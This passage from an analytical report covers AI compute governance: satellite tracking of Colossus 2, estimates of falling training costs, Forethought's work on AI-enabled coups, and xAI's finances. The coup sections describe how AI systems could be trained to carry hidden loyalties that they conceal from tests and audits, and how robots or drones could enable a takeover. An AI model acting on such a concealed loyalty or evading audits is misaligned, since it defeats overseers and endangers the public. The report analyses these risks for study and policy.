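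The site did grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its IT power at 239 megawatts in January, 490 in April and 946 by the middle of June. By then the equipment and buildings had cost about $35.8 billion. With Epoch's usual 40% added for cooling and other overheads, total power was about 335 megawatts in January and 1.3 gigawatts in June. It therefore passed a gigawatt in the spring, close to the May date that Epoch predicted when it disputed Musk's claim. Epoch had earlier forecast February, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In mid-May Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted about 59 gas turbines at the power plant that supplies the site, with about 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity.

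This is good evidence that a few analysts with commercial satellite images can measure a very large site to within a useful margin, but weaker evidence that they could find one whose owner wanted to hide it. Musk was advertising Colossus 2, and the error the analysts caught was an exaggeration. Epoch finds data centres partly through company announcements and news reports, and estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

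An owner could also hide a run by training more slowly. On the earlier estimates, the final run of Grok 4 drew an average of about 250 megawatts for 51 days. Spread over a year, the same run would need about 28,000 H100 chips and 35 megawatts. Epoch says it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. The model would be most of a year out of date when it was finished, which would matter a lot to a company selling a chatbot but much less to someone who wanted one specific dangerous capability.

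Satellite images also can't show what the chips are computing. Epoch lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as users of Colossus 2, but says that at many sites it can't tell who is using the chips or how many. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using imagery alongside other tools to monitor future AI agreements. A government would need the developer or its cloud provider to report what a run is for.

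### Why leaders can stay ahead while costs fall

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the biggest spenders can keep their lead even though any given model gets cheaper to match every year. They write the performance p that an investment of i dollars can buy as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the number of operations that the money buys, which rises as chips improve, and f_a is the performance that those operations produce, which rises as algorithms improve. When either one rises, there are two effects:

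- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it.
- The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance, for the biggest spenders as well as everyone else.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This drop in the cost of reaching a given level of performance is the access effect. The performance effect is that a company still spending $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better model.

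Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers: a company that spends heavily, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. As efficiency improves, the company is the first to train a model with a new capability. The firm gets there later and the individual later still, by which time the company has more capable models. If the capability is dangerous, only a few large developers have it at first, and governments know who they are. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest spenders would address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

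The example assumes that everybody's budget stays the same, but the leaders' budgets have grown fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the leaders' effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows fifteenfold a year, while that of someone with a fixed supply of chips only triples. Leaders also publish less of what they discover than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

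Some algorithmic improvements are worth more to people with a lot of compute, which would widen the gap further. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that progress has mostly favoured large training runs. The Epoch post is more cautious, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large.

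### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The length of the leaders' head start depends on how quickly the access effect works. Take a capability that costs $500 million to reach, about what Epoch estimated for the final run of Grok 4. If that cost falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

cost = $500 million ÷ r^t

If the cost of the capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, it will be about $56 million after two years, a little less than Aum Shinrikyo spent on its sarin programme. If it falls by a factor of 16 a year, it will be about $2 million, which a small company could afford.

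The lower of the two proposed rates comes from a 2024 study, led by Anson Ho, of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. The study looked only at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

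The higher rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and estimated how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach each score had fallen. The median across the groups was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted toward the groups he judged most reliable was about 60. His method counts techniques that help developers catch up, such as training on a stronger model's outputs, which is one reason the figure is so much higher.

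| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range | $500 million capability after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study led by Ho | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | $56 million |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2× to 50× | $14 million |
| Personal best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× | 2× to 50× | $5 million |
| Scher, median | 16× | mostly 10× to 100× | $2 million |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | mostly 10× to 100× | $140,000 |

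The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others reflect the researcher's judgment or different ways of choosing the data. The second row is from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and found faster progress than earlier studies had. They also tried a method much like Scher's and got a median of about 10, but they considered it unreliable. The third row is a personal estimate from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and Epoch as a whole doesn't necessarily share it.

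Rohin Shah, one of their co-authors, argued with Scher in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*. He first said the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16, though the weighted average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objections are harder to answer. In one version of the analysis, the yearly rates for different scores ranged from 1.2 to more than 19,000. Developers also increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress.

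Yet Scher and Shah ended up close together. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match a particular DeepSeek model using a twentieth of its training compute. Shah forecast about a thirteenth, although he thought this would overstate real catch-up progress. He agreed that 3 was too low a rate for catching up.

The price of running models gives some evidence of slower progress. *Efficiency vs Capability* reports that, after adjusting for better hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on a set of hard science questions has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year. But running a model is different from training one, and Scher treats price data as only a small reason to lower his estimate.

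The catch-up rate is the relevant one for judging who could build a dangerous model, since someone who wants a known capability would use every available shortcut. A factor of about 10 a year seems a reasonable middle estimate, though the true rate could be much higher or lower. Chips also get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That gain is small next to the gain from algorithms, and the memory shortage may have reduced it.

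The same formula gives the wait before a budget of B dollars can buy a capability that now costs C:

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)

If the cost of the $500 million capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a group with Aum Shinrikyo's $69 million would wait 1.8 years to afford it. If the cost falls by a factor of 10 a year, the group would wait about ten months. A group with $900,000, the cost of the September 11 attacks, would wait 5.8 years at the slower rate or 2.7 years at the faster one. These waits are too short in one respect, because they cover the compute for one successful run but not staff or failed attempts.

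### Three objections

An owner can rent chips instead of building anything like Colossus 2. SpaceXAI itself now rents to Google and Reflection as well as Anthropic, according to the technology news site ServerNews. But renting adds a supplier who can count the chip-hours, switch off the machines and, under one of the measures that Sastry and colleagues discuss, report large training runs to a regulator. A provider would find it hard to overlook a run the size of Grok 4's. This check weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, matching Grok 4 after two years would take about 27 million H100-hours, or 10,000 chips for almost four months. If it improves by a factor of 16 a year, the run would take about a million H100-hours, or 1,000 chips for 40 days, and a customer could split that between several providers. There is also no outside supplier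 to act as a check when the owner is the provider.

The second objection is that a latecomer can skip much of the work by training on a better model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and needed about 3% of the training compute. Matsuoka estimates that matching the previous frontier by distillation and further training on a freely available model already costs about a fortieth of his $1.5 billion figure for a frontier run, or a little under $40 million.

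The defence of the cost barrier is that distillation needs a teacher model. As the Epoch newsletter post points out, it lets a smaller run reach a level that a larger run has already reached, but not go beyond it. Somebody still has to pay to train the larger model, so the developers who discover new capabilities remain few and visible, and they can limit who uses their models. This is a good answer to the worry that distillation will produce many new frontier developers, but a poor one to the worry about copies of last year's frontier models, especially if the teacher's weights are already public.

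The last and most serious objection is that the performance effect concerns how a model ranks against others, while its ability to help someone make a weapon depends on how capable it is in absolute terms. A biologist with bad intentions needs only a model that is good enough, even if better ones exist.

Cyberattacks show the difference. In July 2026 the British and American government AI testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had promised to release its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test that involved a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The leaders were well ahead, as Pilz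 and colleagues would expect, but Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended network autonomously. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would see a smaller gap.

Pilz and colleagues give two answers to this problem. The leaders' better models can help with defence, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and governments can prepare in the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread. Both answers work better for software than for biology. Pilz and colleagues think that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker one. They also describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is no more useful for the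 task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best model has almost no advantage over a cheap one. If helping to make a particular pathogen has such a ceiling, the leaders' advantage disappears there too.

Some dangerous models need little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Sastry and colleagues list such models among the limits of their approach, along with algorithmic progress and attempts to evade the controls.

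For general-purpose models the barrier falls more gradually. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100 running for a year provides 8,760 chip-hours, about 1/28,000 of the Grok 4 run. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, a year of training on that chip could match Grok 4 about nine years after the model's release in 2025. At a factor of 16, it would take under four years. Both estimates assume that efficiency gains continue at the same rate for runs this small. If progress favours large runs as much as the transformer experiment suggests, it will take longer.

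## The case that the danger is concentrated control of AI

If the biggest spenders always get the best models first, the most dangerous models will be in the hands of a few executives and officials, which alarms people who worry about concentrated power. They think the actors to worry about already run frontier projects, and that the worst thing one of them could do with a model is take over a country. People who worry about terrorists find the same situation reassuring, because governments have only a few developers to watch.

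Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in the most detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle very advanced AI. They argue that one person or a small group could use such AI to seize power, even in an established democracy, and that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do so. They make no claim about how common power-seekers are.

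In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson ranked the risk of such coups above AI-assisted terrorism, though he hadn't thought about the comparison in depth. He reasoned that very few people want to kill everyone, and everybody with power has a reason to stop them. Many people want more power, however, and some of them will be running AI companies or countries. The case against wealthy funders was weakest on intent, since most rich people show no sign of wanting mass murder. This argument doesn't have the same weakness, because wanting more power is an ordinary motive.

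### Why a coup needs other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt one. Davidson takes the explanation from *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce victory, to persuade soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. If nobody objects, soldiers start to side with the plotters. A tenth of an army can win this way, as long as the rest don't know what their comrades think. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution, so they wouldn't believe the announcement.

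An elected leader can also take power slowly, by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters until nothing constrains the leader. Davidson calls this an executive coup and gives Venezuela as the clearest example. It still needs officials, judges and police to cooperate. AI matters to both kinds of coup because it could do the work of the people who might refuse.

The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It would have to beat top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and be able to control robots that replace soldiers. Forethought calculates that if AI systems used computation as efficiently as a human brain does, one project could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030. Each would work around the clock, about five times the hours of a human employee, giving the project the labour of 5 to 50 billion people. The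 efficiency assumption is a big one, but even a thousandth of that labour would exceed the workforce of any company.

### Three ways to do without them

In this literature, an AI system is loyal to someone if its training makes it put that person's wishes ahead of everyone else's. The simplest route to a coup is open loyalty to the head of an institution, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. Suppose an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because war looks likely, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The head of state then gives an illegal order, and some of the robots obey. No one has to plan the coup in advance, because the head of state only has to insist, as commander-in-chief, that the robots follow orders.

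A company can't ask an army for that, so its leader would need a hidden loyalty. Forethought describes how a chief executive might spread one:

1. The company replaces its researchers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction from management.
2. The chief executive tells them to train the next generation of models to favour the chief executive and conceal it. This may not be illegal, so the systems comply.
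3. Each generation trains the next in the same way.
4. The government and the army buy the later models, or use them to design weapons.

By the time the army tests the models it has bought, their loyalty is several generations old and they have had a lot of help in passing tests. This would have been very hard in 2025, because training a frontier model took many people and some of them would have noticed, but Step 1 removes those people.

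The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. High training costs add to this danger. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of frontier projects, and thinks the first project to automate its own research could pull far ahead. Access could also narrow inside a project. A company might restrict its most dangerous models to a few staff for good safety reasons, exempt its chief executive from the restriction, and later replace the staff.

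Someone with exclusive access to the models could use them to plan political strategy, hack other people's autonomous weapons or build weapons in secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company becomes able to attack the government without ever having to sell anything to the army. It automates its whole workforce, takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the factories make thousands of tiny drones to attack officials.

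Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%. He called the figure "very made up", and it mainly reflects how seriously he takes the idea. He imagined two doubtful steps, each with perhaps a 40% chance, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or a president could carry out a coup.

### Presidents and chief executives

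A company has exclusive access to the model by default because it built it, while a president would have to intervene to get that access. In most other ways the president's path is easier. A president can publicly demand loyal systems and claim a legal right to them. A company's leader has to keep the loyalty secret for years, and Davidson pointed out how easily that secrecy could fail. If anyone keeps a copy of the weights, a test invented five years later could expose the plot. Armies also use hundreds of different specialised systems, and contractors check the designs, so a loyalty planted in a chatbot may not spread to military drones.

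History also has more examples of leaders seizing power than of companies doing so. The best-known company case is the "banana republic", in which an American fruit company arranged a coup in a poor country. Davidson wasn't aware of any arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over. He attributed this to two obstacles: soldiers loyal to the state operate the weapons, and several rival suppliers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a single dominant AI company would remove the second.

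Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggested another deterrent. He argued that a company that can train a model to hide whom it serves should worry that the model is also hiding aims of its own, and that the plot will end with the AI in charge. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have better tests than any outsider, and a company willing to sell the model everywhere has already decided to live with that risk. He did agree that a plotter would probably have to spread the model faster than rivals spread theirs, which would make a careful company hesitate, though careful companies are the ones that least need deterring.

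Researchers have since begun to study hidden loyalties directly. A paper by Kwon and colleagues, summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, defines one as a loyalty that somebody deliberately gave a model and did not disclose. It classifies them by how wide a range of situations triggers them and how freely the model chooses what to do. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalties, while checks on the training data worked better.

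Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages, but mainly considers attackers who tamper with a developer's training data without its knowledge. A developer's owner who plants a secret loyalty also decides who sees the training data, and can refuse the audit most likely to find it.

Threat models have been slow to include the people who control AI companies. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists four kinds of actor who might corrupt a model: nation states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI. Its insider acts out of ideology, grievance or foreign recruitment, and has only one employee's access. The list omits owners and chief executives, whom Forethought considers the most likely culprits.

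### What an owner's money adds

Any chief executive of a leading lab could in principle follow Forethought's steps, so private wealth matters only if it makes them easier. One way it does so is by giving the chief executive control of the company. A board can dismiss a hired chief executive, but an owner with most of the votes, as Elon Musk has at SpaceX, can replace the board. Forethought proposes, among other rules, that a company's AI should refuse to help executives escape oversight by the board or the shareholders, but this rule has little force when the chief executive holds most of the votes.

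Wealth could also turn into power faster than it does now. Hadshar made this point in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Today, a billionaire who wants something done has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and organisations become unwieldy beyond a certain size. If AI could do the work, the billionaire would only have to buy more computing power and run more copies. Hadshar accepts that a shortage of chips would slow this down.

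An owner who pays for everything doesn't need customers. Companies that depend on sales have to release their models, which spreads the capabilities around. Forethought expects a single centralised project to share less because it would have no competitors for market share, and an owner with no interest in sales would be just as free to keep a model private. But that owner couldn't use loyal systems inside the state, because an army that isn't a customer wouldn't be running the owner's models. The owner would have to rely on exclusive access, which requires a large lead over every other lab. With Anthropic alone spending nearly $10 billion on compute in a quarter, hardly anyone could maintain that lead without revenue. The main concern is therefore an owner who sells a great deal of AI but isn't accountable to anyone.

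### Power without a coup

Much of the newer work on power concentration describes scenarios without a coup. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar described a country where no one breaks the constitution and elections continue after AI has taken over most jobs. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI that favours the companies that made it. Voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

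She thinks this could happen because people would lose the leverage that comes from their work. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to care what the workers want, much as oil-rich governments often neglect their citizens. To follow events, people might also have to rely on AI tools that somebody else has biased.

Hadshar agrees that the strongest objection is that almost everyone would lose from concentrated control of AI, including some of today's elites and people at the AI companies that fell behind, so they would band together to stop it. She answers that change could be too fast for institutions to react, people might mistake it for ordinary corruption, wars or unemployment could distract them, and rising share prices could keep the existing elites happy.

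The argument about speed matters most, and it depends on AI starting to improve itself very quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while none of them can vastly out-think the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correcting it fail. Hadshar offers an explanation for both, but it assumes that AI replaces nearly all human work. If AI stopped at the level of late 2025, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, of the kind seen before in history.

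### Safeguards, and who controls them

Forethought proposes a long list of safeguards. The main ones appear below, with the person best placed to undo each.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and to refuse to plant loyalties | All three routes | The developer that writes the rules |
| Let outsiders audit models, training data and code | Hidden loyalties | The owner, or whoever picks the auditors |
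| Apply security controls to senior executives too | Hidden loyalties, private use of unrestricted models | The owner |
| Buy military AI from several suppliers and split command of it | Singular and hidden loyalties | The head of state |
| Share strong models with staff, auditors and legislators | Exclusive access | Whoever holds the models and chips |

The safeguards are aimed at most of the people in the last column. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They think the safeguards would still help, because many people who would take power if it came easily wouldn't work hard to get it. Dismantling an established safeguard also alerts everyone else. This argument is reasonable for opportunists but weaker for someone determined.

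The capture of a safeguard is harder to address than its removal. A president who sincerely fears a coup by an AI company might think it safest to put allies in charge of inspecting it, but those inspectors would then have access to everything needed for a coup of their own. Forethought finds the same problem with a committee to interpret the rules that AI systems follow, since the committee could seize power if widely deployed systems fully deferred to it. Hadshar says that many safeguards may only move the risk around. Government oversight, for example, makes a company coup less likely but makes it easier for the government to abuse its position.

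Davidson proposes avoiding a single guardian. Two companies that train their models separately could check each other's models for hidden loyalties, and one company's system could steer a military robot while the other's could shut it down. The two companies would have to be roughly equal, because a company that is far behind can't reliably audit the leader.

The danger of concentrated control is a reason to want more than one frontier developer. This conflicts with the unilateralist's curse, because each additional developer raises the chance that someone takes a harmful step. Davidson thinks two labs would give much of the protection against a coup, so the case for a third or fourth is weaker, and for a tenth weaker still. A wealthy newcomer reduces the risk of concentrated control only if the field would otherwise shrink to one developer.

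### Wide access as the remedy

Some people think the answer to concentrated control of AI is to make it available to everyone. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that strict controls on developing models would give a few companies control of the most powerful ones. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has also argued for open models as a protection against control by a few firms. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes a milder position. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, but objects that a handful of private companies now decide who can work at the frontier. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with them, and rejects "openness at all costs".

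Open weights would help against some of the routes Forethought describes. Nobody has exclusive access to a model that anyone can download. Outsiders could also test it for hidden loyalties, and retest it whenever someone invents a better method. Davidson thinks this kind of exposure might deter a plotter. Outsiders would still lack the training data unless the developer released it too.

Releasing model weights does less to close the gap in computing power. Someone with eight chips can run one copy of a large model, while the owner of 200,000 chips can run 25,000. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Releasing weights doesn't change who makes or owns the chips. A developer that releases some weights can also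 keep its best model private. Terrorists can get released weights as easily as other citizens can, so the marginal risk of each release matters.

Forethought would decide how widely to share each AI capability separately. It would make AI that is good at strategy and general office work public where possible, and give hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems. Several government bodies would oversee military research, and a company's staff and auditors would share access to its AI research tools. Moving from one holder to several provides most of the protection against concentrated control, and sharing with a few trusted groups helps terrorists much less than publication does. This seems a better default than open weights for everything, but somebody has to choose the trusted groups, which brings back the problem of capture that an open release avoids.

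### Private owners as a check on the state

The opposite worry is that governments are more dangerous than companies. They already have the armies and the police, and elected leaders dismantled democracy in Venezuela and weakened it in Hungary. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that states tend to expand their powers during pandemics, wars and economic shocks, and it recommends that emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a set time. On this view, a company's ability to refuse a president is worth protecting, and tighter state control would remove it.

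Hadshar gives an extreme version in the interview with Qureshi. A well-meaning company could hide a loyalty in the systems it sells to the government, so that it could switch them off if the government used them to seize power. Audits for hidden loyalties would stop this safeguard too. But the public could not tell this company from one planning its own coup.

Ordinary refusal is easier to defend, but competition weakens it. Davidson thinks companies would bargain from a weak position if a president demanded AI without safeguards and several of them could supply it, because the president would need only one to agree. So rivalry between companies, which protects the public against any one of them, also makes them a weaker check on the government.

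Companies may also prefer to work with the state. *The Digital Gorilla* lists lobbying, regulatory capture, political donations and ownership of infrastructure as the ways firms constrain governments, but a firm can also use each of them to control a government. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the centralisation of power among the risks it assesses. Its example is three large AI companies selling their data to a government for surveillance.

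None of this supports putting all frontier AI under the state. Forethought advises against a single national project unless other risks make one necessary, because nobody outside it would have the skill to check it. Davidson thinks a carefully designed national project could still be safer than the situation in 2025, when little restrained either the companies or the president, but he would prefer several regulated companies. Hadshar favours an international body that contracts with competing developers, on the model of Intelsat, the organisation countries set up to run communications satellites.

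When asked whether she would trust companies or governments more, Hadshar said there was no robust answer. People who favor companies expect them to be more competent, while those who favor governments cite elections and stronger checks on power. Private ownership is most convincing as a check on the state when a board, several investors and the staff all have some say in what the company refuses, because a president would have to persuade only one person if a single owner controlled the company.

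## Can money buy a place at the frontier? xAI and other well-funded entrants

The rough count of 94 people who could fund a frontier programme assumes that anyone who spends enough will get a frontier model. Rich founders and well-funded start-ups have been trying for several years, and most of them haven't built one. xAI is the most useful case to study because it started late, its founder was the richest person in the world, and it now belongs to a listed company that has to publish its accounts.

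### xAI's first two years

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers from labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company released its first model, Grok-1, that November. In xAI's own tests, it scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 and well below GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

xAI then spent heavily on chips. In 2024 it took over a former Electrolux factory in Memphis and turned it into Colossus, a data centre for training Grok. The company says it installed 100,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the most widely used type of AI chip) in 122 days and another 100,000 in the next 92. The site now holds roughly 220,000, a mixture of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to *Anthropic Gets in Bed With SpaceX as the AI Race Turns Weird* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that a project like this would normally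 take about four years, three for planning and one for installation. Huang was praising a large customer, but the speed was real. xAI saved time by reusing a building and by running gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a full grid connection.

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and it went to the top of Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. xAI also published a chart on which Grok 3 beat o3-mini, then OpenAI's best available reasoning model, in a mathematics competition. OpenAI staff objected that the chart credited Grok with its most common answer over 64 attempts but left out the same figure for o3-mini. On first attempts, o3-mini at its highest setting was ahead. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

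Grok 4, released in July 2025, did better against its rivals. It scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, about twice the previous best score by a commercial model. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, says in its stock market filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that within two years of its first release Grok reached frontier-level results on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written science questions. The company says this was faster than other leading developers had reported. That is plausible, though xAI had the advantages of starting later.

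### Whose money it was

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. xAI had merged with the social network X in March 2025. Musk controlled all three companies, so the filing combines their past accounts as if they had always been one business. The "AI segment" includes X's advertising and subscriptions as well as Grok, and some of its losses come from X. The segment lost $1.6 billion from operations in 2024, $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first three months of 2026.

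Capital spending, mainly on data centres and chips, was much larger than revenue:

| Period | AI revenue | AI capital spending | Capital spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion | $4.00 |
| January–March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $7.7 billion | $9.40 |
| July–September 2026 | $7.6 billion | $16.4 billion | $2.20 |

The figures in the last row come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Revenue had risen ninefold in a year because SpaceX was by then renting out much of its computing capacity.

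Adding the operating losses to the capital spending would count many of the chips twice, because the losses include the falling value of chips the company has already bought. SpaceX also reports adjusted EBITDA, a measure of earnings that leaves out this depreciation. With that measure in place of the operating losses, the AI business needed about $14 billion in cash in 2025 and $8.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before interest.

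Most of xAI's money came from other investors, although Musk's fortune would, on paper, have covered all of it. The company announced funding rounds of $6 billion in May 2024, $6 billion in December 2024 and $20 billion in January 2026. The investors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the fund manager Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Nvidia. The announcements did not include a figure for Musk's own contribution.

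Lenders paid for part of the hardware. SpaceX's combined interest bill was $1.9 billion in 2025, and the company says it rose by $365 million that year mainly because of new term loans, senior notes and financing for the AI segment's GPUs. Since the merger, SpaceX's satellite internet business, Starlink, has also been able to help fund AI, but in the first quarter of 2026 its segment earned about $0.8 billion more than its capital spending, less than a tenth of what the AI business needed. SpaceX's listing in June 2026 brought in public shareholders.

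xAI shows that a very rich person with a record of building companies can persuade others to pay for frontier AI and still keep control, but not that one person can pay for it alone. According to the filing, each share in Musk's class carries ten votes, and he will be able to decide the outcome of shareholder votes. His other companies also helped. X supplied data and users, and SpaceX was a buyer that could absorb the losses. Few of the 94 people have anything similar, and most of them could probably raise a sum closer to what they own.

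### Chips that xAI couldn't fill

By 2025 xAI had more chips than it could use. Its Colossus data centre used less than half of its computing capacity that year, according to a New York Times report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them* (2026). This fits with Epoch's estimate that the final training run of Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, or 14% of the about 1.75 billion that 200,000 chips provide in a year. xAI would have needed several more training runs of that size, or many more users, to keep the site busy.

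Some of the problem was technical. Ludlow (2026) reported in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* that the company had planned to train its most advanced models on three linked data centre campuses, but found delays in passing data between sites when it connected Colossus 1 to the other two. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so a slow link leaves many of them idle. Ludlow's account relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but it would explain why the company had spare chips even though it was short of good models.

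Demand for Grok was also low. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted an analyst's estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. Anthropic had more users than its computing capacity could serve. Musk agreed to rent Colossus to Anthropic three months after calling the company "evil" (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026).

### What Anthropic and Google pay

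Published figures for Anthropic's payments range from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month because they refer to different contracts and dates.

The lower figure comes from the agreements of May 2026. According to SpaceX's description, quoted in Willison (2026), they set a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, reduced in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either side could end them with 90 days' notice. The capacity was spread across Colossus and Colossus 2, but Matsuoka treated the same sum as the rent for Colossus 1 alone. His price per chip is therefore probably too high, as is the $2.1 billion that 51 days on the whole site would cost at that rate.

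The higher figure covers everything Anthropic has since agreed to rent. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) takes it from Anthropic's IPO filing. Payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and could total $120.5 billion through 2029.

Actual payments between July and September were somewhere in the middle. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of its $14.58 billion in revenue. That is about $5 billion, or $1.7 billion a month, and makes up two thirds of the AI segment's revenue.

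Anthropic is committed to paying much less than $120.5 billion, because it can cancel with 90 days' notice once fixed periods end in January and March 2027. If it gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay for five to seven months at the December rate, or at most about $15–22 billion.

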